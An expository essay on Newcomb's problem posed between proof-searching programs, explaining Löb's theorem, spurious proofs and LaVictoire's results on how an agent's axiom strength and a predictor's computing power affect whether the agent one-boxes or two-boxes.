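# Agents that trust or simulate their predictor in Newcomb's problem: how strength of axioms and computing power trade off

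## Newcomb's problem as a problem between two programs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and its information. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969. Neal observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus.

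Newcomb's problem can be stated mathematically if the agent and the predictor are computer programs that can read each other's source code. The agent is a program A(), which returns 1 if it takes only the opaque box and 2 if it takes both. The predictor is a program Ω(), which returns 1 if it predicts one-boxing and fills the box, and 2 if it leaves the box empty. The agent's payoff depends on what each program can prove about the other and on how long each can compute. The agent can earn the million if it has stronger axioms than the predictor, but can end up with only the thousand if it has more computing power.

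| | Ω()=1: opaque box full | Ω()=2: opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A()=1: take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A()=2: take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers win more money on average. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. At these stakes, one-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it, so it recommends one-boxing.

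The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The agent's choice can't change that, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way. A friend who could see into the opaque box would urge the agent to take both, whatever she saw. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, so it recommends two-boxing. Its defenders grant that two-boxers usually leave with $1,000, but answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent reaches it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

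### Two ways to predict a program

If the chooser is a program, the predictor can predict its choice by running the program or by proving something about it. It is unclear how a predictor would predict a human's choice.

Running the agent's program predicts its choice because a deterministic program gives the same output every time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work they must give the same answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends one-boxing by people on the same ground. He argues that if the predictor simulates you, you "lead a double life inside the Predictor's head", and your decision determines what the simulation does. Neal argues that only simulation could make predictions of a person nearly perfect, and that a person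 who might be the simulation should take one box even under causal decision theory.

But predicting a program's output by running it takes as long as the program itself takes. It also fails when two programs each begin by running the other, since neither gets past the first step. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out this regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and use proofs to avoid it. For example, a program might test whether an enormous number is prime and then return 1 whatever the answer. Running it could take centuries, but proving that it returns 1, given that the test eventually ends, takes two lines. A program can also search for proofs about another program that is itself searching for proofs, without either having to run the other. Both methods remain in use. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld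 discusses how compatible programs that use proofs are with programs that use simulation.

### What the proofs need

A proof belongs to a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. Peano Arithmetic (PA) has axioms for counting, adding and multiplying natural numbers, and for induction. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and, by induction, that every number is even or odd. Since one can encode programs, their runs and proofs as numbers, PA also proves statements such as "this program returns 1". ZFC is the standard set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work. It proves everything that PA proves. It also proves statements about PA, because in ZFC one can form the set of natural numbers and show that PA's axioms hold in it. The notation □T φ means "the formal system T proves φ".

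A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system would prove both that A() returns 1 and that it returns 2. Consistency is itself a claim about numbers. PA is consistent if no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives this as its example of a statement about every natural number.

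A system is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. ZFC proves that PA is sound. In particular, it proves "if PA proves that A() returns 1, then A() returns 1".

PA is weaker than ZFC, but it can prove the output of any program that halts. Take a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 twice and returns x. Its execution trace, the step-by-step record of the run, is x = 0, x = 1, x = 2, return 2. PA can prove the arithmetic that leads from each entry to the next, so the trace can be turned into a proof that the program returns 2. The same method works for a run of any length, though the proof grows faster than the run. After N steps a program may have filled about N cells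 of memory, so writing out the memory at every step can take on the order of N² symbols. A reader offered this correction to LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015). A program that runs forever has no finished trace, and PA may be unable to prove that it never halts.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms. A one-line program B() that always returns 2 illustrates this. PA proves that B() returns 2, but it does not prove "PA has no proof that B() returns 1". An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that B() returns 1, so ruling out such a proof amounts to proving PA consistent. Barasz and colleagues give an equivalent example and show that the missing statement becomes provable in PA+1, their name for PA with the extra axiom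 that PA is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent, but PA+2 can, and so on. The theorem also explains why PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" contains no contradiction, since a contradiction there would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

A formal system can therefore trust only weaker systems, since, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes, it can prove the soundness only of those. Two consistent systems also cannot each prove the other's consistency, because each could then combine the two results to prove its own.

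Löb's theorem is a close relative of Gödel's, and less intuitive. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". That looks like a harmless remark about T's reliability, and one might expect T to prove it for every φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves it only where T already proves φ itself:

□T(□T φ → φ) → □T φ

This follows from Gödel's theorem. Let T′ be T with the added axiom that φ is false. If T proves "□T φ → φ", then T′ proves that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when T′ is consistent, so T′ proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The falsity of φ then contradicts T's axioms, so T proves φ.

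For example, let L() be a program that searches all proofs in PA for one showing that L() returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. L() does return 1, although it may seem just as possible that it searches forever. From the source code alone, PA proves "if PA proves that L() returns 1, then L() returns 1". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that L() returns 1, so the search ends. Barasz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their program FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written differently.

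### An agent that searches for proofs

A deterministic program only ever takes one action, so it is not obvious what "the consequences of the other action" could be. Soares and Fallenstein describe this difficulty in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Causal decision theory changes the action and holds fixed everything the action does not cause. When two identical programs play each other, this produces an impossible case in which the same program returns two different outputs. Wei Dai had already proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the origin of updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's agent compares what would logically follow if its program returned one output or another, including the effects on any program that calls it and any program whose output is logically tied to its own.

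Slepnev, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), made this into an algorithm by letting proofs play the part of consequences. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if A() returns this, the payoff is that", up to some maximum length of proof, and takes the action with the highest payoff found. LaVictoire's version goes through the payoffs in order, best first. Here T is the agent's formal system and U() is a program that computes the payoff:

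```
A():
  for u in $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0:
    for a in 1, 2:
      if T has a proof of "A()=a → U()=u"
         at most N symbols long:
        return a
  return 2
```

A() can refer to its own source code by a standard programming device known as quining. The last line is a default for the case where every search fails. The simplest predictor to try the agent on is one that copies its output:

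```
Ω():
  return A()

U():
  opaque = $1,000,000 if Ω()=1, otherwise $0
  if A()=1, return opaque
  if A()=2, return opaque + $1,000
```

Two theorems can be proved from the source code of U() and Ω() without examining the code of A(). If A()=1, then Ω()=1, the box is full and U() returns $1,000,000. If A()=2, then Ω()=2, the box is empty and U() returns $1,000. Both proofs are short, so they fit within any reasonable N.

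The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it found a proof that A()=2 → U()=$1,001,000, it would return 2, and U() would return $1,000. T would then have proved something false about a finished computation, and since T can also prove the true result from the execution trace, T would be inconsistent. A proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 would lead to the same contradiction, so if T is consistent, the agent finds neither proof. It next looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, finds A()=1 → U()=$1,000,000, and returns 1. The predictor also returns 1, so the agent receives $1,000,000.

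Slepnev calls the reason this works "very weird". The agent will take only one action, so most of the implications it considers have false premises. But acting on an implication makes its premise true, so an implication with an impossible payoff would turn out false as soon as the agent acted on it. This argument requires T to be consistent, which T cannot prove, so the agent cannot use the argument to predict its own choice.

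The limit N also matters. After the run ends, its trace yields a proof in T that A()=1. This gives a proof that A()=2 → U()=$1,001,000, because a false premise implies anything. But the trace records the entire search and is far longer than N symbols, so the agent never finds that proof.

### Spurious proofs

A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I do this, I get that" which holds only because the agent does not in fact do this. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post gave a compact illustration. Let the payoff be $1,000 if A()=1 and $5 if A()=2, and suppose that A() returns 2. Then both of these statements are true:

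A()=2 → U()=$5  
A()=1 → U()=$1

The lower line is true because A() does not return 1. It would also be true with any other sum in place of $1, so it does not describe how the payoff works. Yet an agent that consulted these two lines would return 2, which would keep them true.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a case where Löb's theorem guarantees that a long enough proof search leads an agent to choose the smaller payoff. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the bill it takes. It searches for a proof that fixes the payoff of each action, takes the $5 if the proof puts the $5 ahead, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If P is provable, a long enough search finds the proof and the agent takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets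 $5, and the second half is true because its premise, that the agent takes the $10, is false. So the provability of P implies P. The agent's formal system can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem P is provable and the agent takes the $5.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that takes its proofs from a hostile source and chooses $5 when it could have had $10, even though every proof is valid. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out this danger, and adds that it can arise without a hostile source. If the computation behind the $10 is long, the non-spurious proof about it is also long, while the spurious proof can skip that computation and stay short. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one first.

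An agent that searches for the best outcome first avoids much of the danger from spurious proofs. In the choice between bills, it looks first for a way to get $10 and finds the proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10. It never reaches the spurious proof that the $10 bill is worth $0. This works only if T has a proof, within the length limit, that the good action leads to the good payoff. If the predictor copies A(), the connection is clear from the source code. If the predictor does its own reasoning, the agent must prove something about that reasoning, and the agent's axioms determine whether it can.

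A general test to distinguish spurious implications from serious ones would be better than a careful order of search. Under one candidate test, an implication is spurious if its shortest proof works by refuting the premise. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev objects that one can tamper with the formal system to lengthen some proofs and not others, and so get any verdict from the test.

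### Axioms and computing power

Two programs that reason by proof can be unequal in two ways. One may have stronger axioms, which prove everything the other's axioms prove and also that the other's axioms are sound, as ZFC does for PA. Or one may have more computing power, through a longer running time, a higher limit on proof length, or an oracle (a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle).

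Computing power does not make up for missing axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a program that searches the proofs of PA forever will never find a proof that PA is consistent. ZFC does prove it, and a modest search can find the proof. Suppose a predictor fills the box when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent that reasons in PA cannot establish in general that PA's proofs are trustworthy, however fast it runs.

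Stronger axioms don't make up for missing time either. Suppose a program runs for a trillion steps and its code offers no shortcut to the answer. A search through ZFC proofs of at most a million symbols will not find what the program returns, but a long enough search through PA proofs will, because the trace of the run is a proof in PA. Stronger axioms do shorten some proofs, sometimes enormously, but only where there is a general fact to exploit, such as the soundness of PA. ZFC can use that fact to get from "PA proves that A() returns 1" to "A() returns 1" in a few lines, without following the run of A().

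One program can therefore have stronger axioms while the other has more computing power. In both of LaVictoire's main cases, one program searches only ZFC proofs up to length N, and the other searches PA proofs of any length. The cases differ in which program is the agent and which is the predictor.

### Origin of the problem

Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book had defended one-boxing, posed the first puzzle, the one about computing power, to a small mailing list on decision theory in April 2010, under the name "agent simulates predictor". His predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and does not simulate it. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor in full. After doing so, it treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes, which the predictor can foresee. An agent with less computing power might have done better.

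Drescher credited the underlying difficulty to Wei Dai and others, who had discussed versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that raise it, and described "agent simulates predictor" as a distillation of those versions. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's psychological twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The discussion under Dai's 2009 essay already includes the question of whether two AI programs written by different people would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they reasoned well about their own outputs.

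Slepnev published a formal version in May 2011, along with Drescher's statement of the problem. In this version, the predictor has an axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent. One reader objected that this gave the predictor an unfair advantage, and observed that the agent could not have the matching axiom about the predictor without making both systems inconsistent. LaVictoire arrived at much the same construction in 2015, at first without noticing the overlap, and presented it alongside a case in which the agent has the stronger axioms.

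## An agent with stronger axioms trusts the predictor

LaVictoire's first case gives the agent the stronger axioms and the predictor the greater computing power. The predictor goes through the proofs of PA, however long, until it finds one that settles what the agent does:

```
Ω():
  for each proof in PA, shortest first:
    if it proves "A()=1", return 1
    if it proves "A()=2", return 2
```

If PA proved neither statement, the box would stay empty. That never happens, because A() halts and PA can prove what any halting program outputs.

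This proof-search agent now uses ZFC as its formal system T. It searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, trying the four payoffs from $1,001,000 down to $0, and takes both boxes if it finds no proof. The agent and the predictor can each refer to the other's source code, but neither runs the other.

If N is large enough, the agent takes only the opaque box and finds the million in it. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* calls this outcome "agent trusts predictor".

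The predictor returns whatever PA proves about A(). To show that one-boxing leads to a full box, the agent must connect what PA proves about A() with what A() does.

### The lemma

A lemma supplies the connection. Suppose that A() returns either 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof that A() halts. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

A()=1 ↔ □PA(A()=1)

That is, the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The same holds with 2 in place of 1.

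The right-to-left direction of the lemma is that if PA proves A()=1, then A()=1. This is an instance of the soundness of PA, which ZFC proves by showing that PA's axioms hold for the natural numbers. Chow (2018) uses the same fact in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* to prove PA consistent, since a contradiction in PA would mean that the natural numbers both have some property and lack it. He adds that axioms much weaker than ZFC are enough for the argument.

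The left-to-right direction of the lemma is that if A()=1, then PA proves that A()=1. The execution trace supplies the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a successful simulation as "a concrete computational proof" of a program's behaviour. ZFC proves the general fact that every finished run has a matching PA proof and applies it to A(), without writing out the trace of A().

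PA can prove this general fact too. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* discusses a well-known instance: PA proves "if PA proves φ, then PA proves that PA proves φ." This is an instance because a search that finds a proof of φ is itself a finished run. Writing out the argument takes about a dozen pages.

Both arguments are general, so neither gets longer when the agent searches for longer. N appears in them only in the source code of A(), where it takes about log N digits. Raising N from a million to a trillion adds six digits to each mention of N and changes nothing else in the proof. The proof that A() halts is equally short, since A() makes at most eight searches, each through a finite list of strings. LaVictoire states the lemma for a program that halts within N steps. The agent takes far more steps, because the number of strings it must check grows exponentially with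 N, but if the predictor has unlimited time, A() only has to provably halt.

Proving a general theorem can make proofs of its instances much shorter. Consider the statement "T has no proof of a contradiction within m symbols", which *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes can be written in about log m symbols. If T is consistent and has finitely many axioms, T can prove this statement for each m. However, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) presents a theorem, credited to Friedman and Pudlák, that these proofs need at least m^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0, once m is large. A stronger system that proves T consistent can substitute any m into the general statement, which adds only about log m symbols. If ε were 1/2 and m were 10^20, T would need at least ten billion symbols, while the stronger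 system would need a fixed argument and a 21-digit number.

### Why the agent must provably halt

Because A() provably halts, ZFC can prove that the predictor always reaches an answer. If A() ran forever, PA might prove nothing about the agent's action, and the predictor might search forever.

Halting also reduces how much the agent needs to know about PA. "A()=1" means that a certain finished run exists, and a consistent system can prove false statements of this kind. For example, PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" falsely proves that a search for a contradiction in PA ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls a system "1-consistent" if it proves no false statements of this kind. If A() halts, however, the agent only needs to know that PA is consistent. If PA proved A()=1 when in fact A()=2, the trace of the actual run would give a PA proof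 of A()=2, so PA would be inconsistent.

### Why PA cannot supply the soundness direction

An agent that reasoned in PA could prove that a finished run has a matching PA proof, but it could not use the converse, "if PA proves A()=1, then A()=1". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it also proves A()=1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls "the trivial case". PA does prove A()=1 from the trace, and so it proves the implication as well. But that proof works out what the agent does, so it doesn't help an agent that has yet to decide.

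If the agent one-boxes, PA cannot prove "if PA proves A()=2, then A()=2", the implication for the action not taken. If it could, Löb's theorem would give a PA proof of A()=2, and PA would be inconsistent because it also proves A()=1. PA therefore cannot prove that the predictor won't find a faulty proof of two-boxing and leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes.

### The agent's search

The agent starts with the largest payoff and looks for a proof of A()=1 → U()=$1,001,000. As with the predictor that copies A(), such a proof would mean that ZFC is inconsistent, because the agent would act on it by taking only the opaque box, which never contains that much.

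The agent next looks for a proof of A()=2 → U()=$1,001,000. The rules of the game allow this payoff, which two-boxing earns when the box is full, and only the predictor's accuracy excludes it. If the agent found the proof, it would return 2. PA would prove A()=2 from the trace, the predictor would leave the box empty, and U() would return $1,000. ZFC can prove each of these steps, so it would prove both that U() returns $1,000 and that it returns $1,001,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent finishes both searches without finding a proof.

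It moves on to $1,000,000 and looks for a proof that one-boxing yields it. This time there is one:

1. Suppose A()=1.
2. Then PA proves A()=1, because the finished run has a matching PA proof.
3. PA does not prove A()=2, because PA is sound and A() does not return 2.
4. The predictor's search therefore ends at a proof of A()=1, so Ω()=1 and the opaque box is full.
5. The agent takes only the opaque box, so U()=$1,000,000.

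The agent needs axioms stronger than PA only for step 3. The predictor stops at the first proof it finds about the agent's action, and a PA proof of A()=2 might come first. ZFC proves that no such PA proof exists if A()=1.

The proof consists of the lemma and a few lines about the code of Ω() and U(). Suppose it takes a million symbols when N is two million. Then it fits easily, and it also fits for every larger N, because its length grows only with log N. So the agent finds it and returns 1 before reaching the searches for $1,000 and $0. The result would be the same if the agent checked two-boxing first at each payoff. Two-boxing pays either $1,001,000 or $1,000, so a proof that it pays $1,000,000 would again make ZFC inconsistent.

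A() has halted with output 1, so PA has a proof of A()=1, and the predictor's search through all PA proofs finds it after a finite time. PA is consistent, so the predictor does not find a proof of A()=2 first. It returns 1 and fills the box, and the agent receives $1,000,000.

### The predictor's greater computing power

ZFC proves everything that PA proves, including the predictor's result that A()=1. This may look dangerous for the agent, since a proof of A()=1 immediately gives the spurious proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader raises the similar worry that if the predictor can prove that a related agent one-boxes, that agent should be able to prove it too, and would then two-box.

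The limit N on proof length keeps the agent from proving which action it will take before it takes it. Suppose ZFC had a proof of A()=1 a little shorter than N symbols. Adding a few lines would turn it into a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, still within the limit. The agent would find that proof in its second search and return 2, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood about a finished computation. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, every ZFC proof of A()=1 has about N symbols or more.

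The same holds for PA's proofs of A()=1, allowing for the length added by translating them into set theory. A predictor that stopped searching well short of N symbols could not prove that this agent one-boxes, and would leave the box empty. So the agent wins even though the predictor has far more computing power, and it wins only if the predictor has enough power to find proofs that the agent cannot.

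With an alphabet of b symbols, the agent has about b^N strings to check in each search, and the trace of its run is longer than b^N symbols. If the predictor relies on that trace for its proof and tries shorter strings first, it checks more than b^(b^N) strings before it finds the proof.

### Trust as a theorem

The agent's trust in the predictor amounts to a theorem of ZFC:

Ω()=A()

Given the lemma, the proof is short. A() halts and returns 1 or 2. PA proves that A() returns that value and, because PA is sound, does not prove that it returns the other. The predictor's search therefore ends with the correct answer.

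The agent can prove the theorem without running the predictor, and the theorem leaves open whether Ω() returns 1 or 2. The agent therefore knows that the prediction will be right without knowing what it is, just as someone who knows that a calculator works can be sure its answer to a long multiplication will be right before seeing it. This trust rests on a proof rather than on a good record, such as 99 correct predictions out of 100. An agent with enough computing power to follow the predictor's search to its end could learn the prediction itself, but in LaVictoire's second case such an agent ends up with $1,000.

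Duclaux and colleagues also need soundness, since their programs act on proofs about each other. But they assume it as theorists, for a single formal system that all their programs share. LaVictoire's agent can itself prove that the predictor's system is sound, so it can use that fact in its decision.

The predictor does not trust the agent in return. PA cannot prove that ZFC is sound, or even consistent, but the predictor only needs to prove what A() returns. The trace is enough to prove that, whether or not the ZFC proofs that A() relies on are sound.

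The agent could also use a much weaker system than ZFC. Step 3 of its proof needs only the consistency of PA, because if A()=1, PA proves A()=1, and a consistent PA cannot also prove A()=2. An agent that reasoned in PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, could earn the million in the same way. Its system need not even include all of PA. Chow describes how Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in the 1930s from primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system, plus a principle that PA cannot prove. The resulting system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It can prove that PA is consistent, that A() halts and that finished runs have matching PA proofs, which is all that the agent's proof requires.

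### Assumptions from outside the model

The agent proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. We can conclude that it will one-box by reasoning about it from outside, but the agent does not prove this itself, because the conclusion depends on assumptions that it cannot establish.

The main assumption is that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. PA is then consistent too, since any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC. The argument does not require ZFC to be sound. If ZFC had a contradiction that the agent could reach within N symbols, the agent would "prove" in its first search that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. It would still one-box, but only because it checks one-boxing first. If it checked two-boxing first, it would take both boxes and receive $1,000.

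Only a few mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. According to Chow, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in 2010 that he seriously suspected PA was inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small fragment of arithmetic was inconsistent, but withdrew it after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found an error. Chow thinks that because every consistency proof assumes something, one eventually has to accept an assumption without proof.

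The result also assumes that N is large enough for the agent to find the $1,000,000 proof. If N is so small that the agent finds no proof for any payoff, it takes both boxes by default. PA proves this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

Finally, each program must have the other's correct source code, both must run exactly as written, and the predictor must be able to search for as long as it takes. No physical computer meets the last condition for every N. But for a given N the predictor needs only a finite search, so a search with a very high limit on proof length is enough.

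## An agent with more computing power simulates the predictor

Drescher's agent has enough time to run the whole predictor and learn what the opaque box contains before it chooses. The result stays the same whichever action the agent then considers. Whether the box is empty or full, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes. As Drescher put it in terms of probability, the agent gives the prediction probability 1 once it has deduced it, and conditioning on either action doesn't change that.

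The predictor can work out, without running the agent, that the agent will compute the prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes whatever the prediction is. So it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

Causal decision theorists give the same argument for two-boxing, but nothing in this agent's design favours causal reasoning. A proof-search agent tries to prove what follows from each action, and it one-boxes against a predictor that copies its output. It two-boxes here because it has enough computing power to derive the prediction without assuming anything about its own choice.

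One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post thought the problem contradicts itself, because the prediction depends on what the agent will do, yet the agent treats the prediction as fixed. LaVictoire's second case answers this objection with two specific programs that behave this way.

### The two programs

The second case exchanges the formal systems of the first. The predictor now reasons in ZFC but searches only proofs of at most N symbols:

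```
Ω():
  for each ZFC proof of at most N symbols:
    if it proves "A()=1", return 1
    if it proves "A()=2", return 2
  return 2
```

The agent is the same proof-search program as before, except that it reasons in PA and searches proofs of any length.

No ordinary program can carry out the agent's search as written, because the first search never ends if PA has no proof that any action yields $1,001,000. The agent needs either a halting oracle or a limit M on the length of its proofs, set far above N. With a limit, the argument still holds as long as M is large enough to allow a PA proof built from the predictor's whole execution trace.

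Such an M is enormous, since the trace covers a search through about b^N strings in an alphabet of b symbols. If b is 2 and N is 1,000, b^N has 302 digits. An M of b^(10N) would be more than enough for large N. Writing that number out in full would take more than N symbols, but the expression "b^(10N)" takes only a few, so the predictor can still reason about the agent briefly.

### Why the agent takes both boxes

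The predictor's search is finite, so Ω() returns 1 or 2. PA can prove which value it returns from the trace of the search, and the agent's limit is large enough to allow that proof.

Suppose first that Ω()=1, so the box is full and PA proves A()=2 → U()=$1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. As in the first case, such a proof would make its formal system inconsistent, so this search fails. The next search succeeds, and the agent returns 2.

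Now suppose that Ω()=2. The box is empty, and PA proves both of these:

A()=1 → U()=$0  
A()=2 → U()=$1,000

If the opaque box is empty, neither action can yield $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. PA would again be inconsistent if it proved that either action yields one of those sums, or that one-boxing yields $1,000. The agent therefore first finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000, and again returns 2.

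### What the predictor proves

ZFC can prove A()=2 without settling which of the two cases holds:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so Ω()=1 or Ω()=2.
2. Whichever value Ω() returns, PA proves it within M symbols, because a finished run has a matching PA proof.
3. PA is consistent, so the agent never acts on a proof that promises a payoff it then fails to receive.
4. If Ω()=1, the agent acts on the proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so A()=2.
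5. If Ω()=2, the agent acts on the proof that two-boxing yields $1,000, so A()=2.

Step 3 needs axioms stronger than PA. LaVictoire derives the link between Ω() and PA's proofs by applying the lemma from the first case to the predictor. The proof doesn't trace either program's run, and N and M appear in it only as short expressions, so its length grows with log N. For large N, it fits easily within the predictor's limit.

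The predictor therefore finds a proof that A()=2. If ZFC is consistent, the predictor can't have found a proof of A()=1 first. It returns 2 and leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000. Because the predictor does not know its own output while it reasons, it also has to consider the case Ω()=1, which never occurs.

Here the agent knows what the prediction is but cannot prove that it is right, whereas in the first case it could prove that the prediction would be right without knowing what it was. Proving the prediction right would require a proof of A()=2, and the limit on proof length again keeps the agent from proving its own action in advance.

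A program that returns 1 without searching does much better. ZFC proves in a few lines that the program one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box and the program collects $1,000,000.

### Slepnev's 2011 version

In Slepnev's formalisation, the agent searches all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor searches proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, and has an axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent.

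The predictor reasons about an unknown sum X in the opaque box. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find out what X is. It will then prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000. If it still one-boxed, it must also have found a proof that one-boxing yields at least X + $1,000. The agent's system would then prove two different payoffs for an action that the agent actually takes, so the system would be inconsistent. The predictor's extra axiom rules this out, so the predictor concludes that the agent two-boxes.

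Because X stands for any sum, this argument would also work if the predictor could choose among a hundred different amounts to put in the box. LaVictoire's version doesn't need an axiom added to prove PA consistent, because ZFC's standard axioms already prove it. Both proofs use the consistency of the agent's system in the same way. The predictor could use PA+1 instead of ZFC, like the agent in the first case.

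### What the agent doesn't know about the predictor

A reader of LaVictoire's post pointed out that in both versions the agent's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent. As far as PA can establish, ZFC might contain a short contradiction, in which case the predictor's answer might have nothing to do with what the agent does. One could argue that such an agent is right to two-box, because it has worked out what the box contains and has no theorem that ties the contents to its choice.

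The same reader still found the agent's theorems worrying. PA proves that one-boxing yields $0, although the program that always returns 1 receives $1,000,000. Within the agent's limit, PA does not prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent would have neither theorem if it were merely ignorant about the predictor, and both if it had a proof that it won't one-box.

This theorem would probably pass the test for spurious proofs that Slepnev discussed, which checks whether the shortest proof works by refuting the premise. The obvious proof of A()=1 → U()=$0 doesn't use the premise. It derives Ω()=2 from the predictor's trace and gets the payoff from the source code of U(), and every line of it is true. The trace also contains the predictor's proof that A()=2, but PA can't derive "A()=2" from "ZFC proves A()=2", so the agent can't use that proof to see that the prediction follows from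 its own design.

### The numbers game

Slepnev also described a game in which the player with less computing power profits from the other's simulation. Soares and Fallenstein retell it with a human and a proof-search agent that can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

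The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human expects the agent to foresee a 9 and choose its best response, and so writes 9. The agent simulates the human, obtains 9, and compares its options. It writes 1, which pays $1, because 0 pays nothing and any number above 1 would push the sum past 10 and also pay nothing.

The same reasoning works for any number h that the human might write, since the agent's best reply is 10 − h. The human can therefore choose the division, and does best by writing 9. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0 rather than 5. Soares and Fallenstein call the human's position an "epistemic high ground" or "first mover advantage", although neither player sees the other's number before writing. They find it unsatisfactory that greater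 predictive power can harm an agent.

Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shrank the game to numbers from 0 to 3, with payment only if the sum is at most 3. If each player writes either 1 or 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the human's first:

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Human writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

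The human writes 2, and the agent, which foresaw this, writes 1. Readers objected that this isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who knows that the other has written 2 does better by writing 1. The game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who foresees with certainty that the other will not swerve has to swerve.

The simulation need not be perfect. Suppose the agent foresees the human's number correctly with probability p and gives the best reply to the number it foresees. Writing 1 always earns the human $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the agent foresees it and nothing otherwise, an average of 2p dollars, so the human does better by writing 2 whenever p is above one half.

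In Slepnev's game, the human writes 9 without showing it or making any promise, and the agent learns the number by computing it. Some readers thought the game illustrates only the familiar power of commitment, since a player who writes 9, shows it and leaves the room gets the same result. But writing 9 in secret would be a gamble against an opponent known to be unable to simulate anyone.

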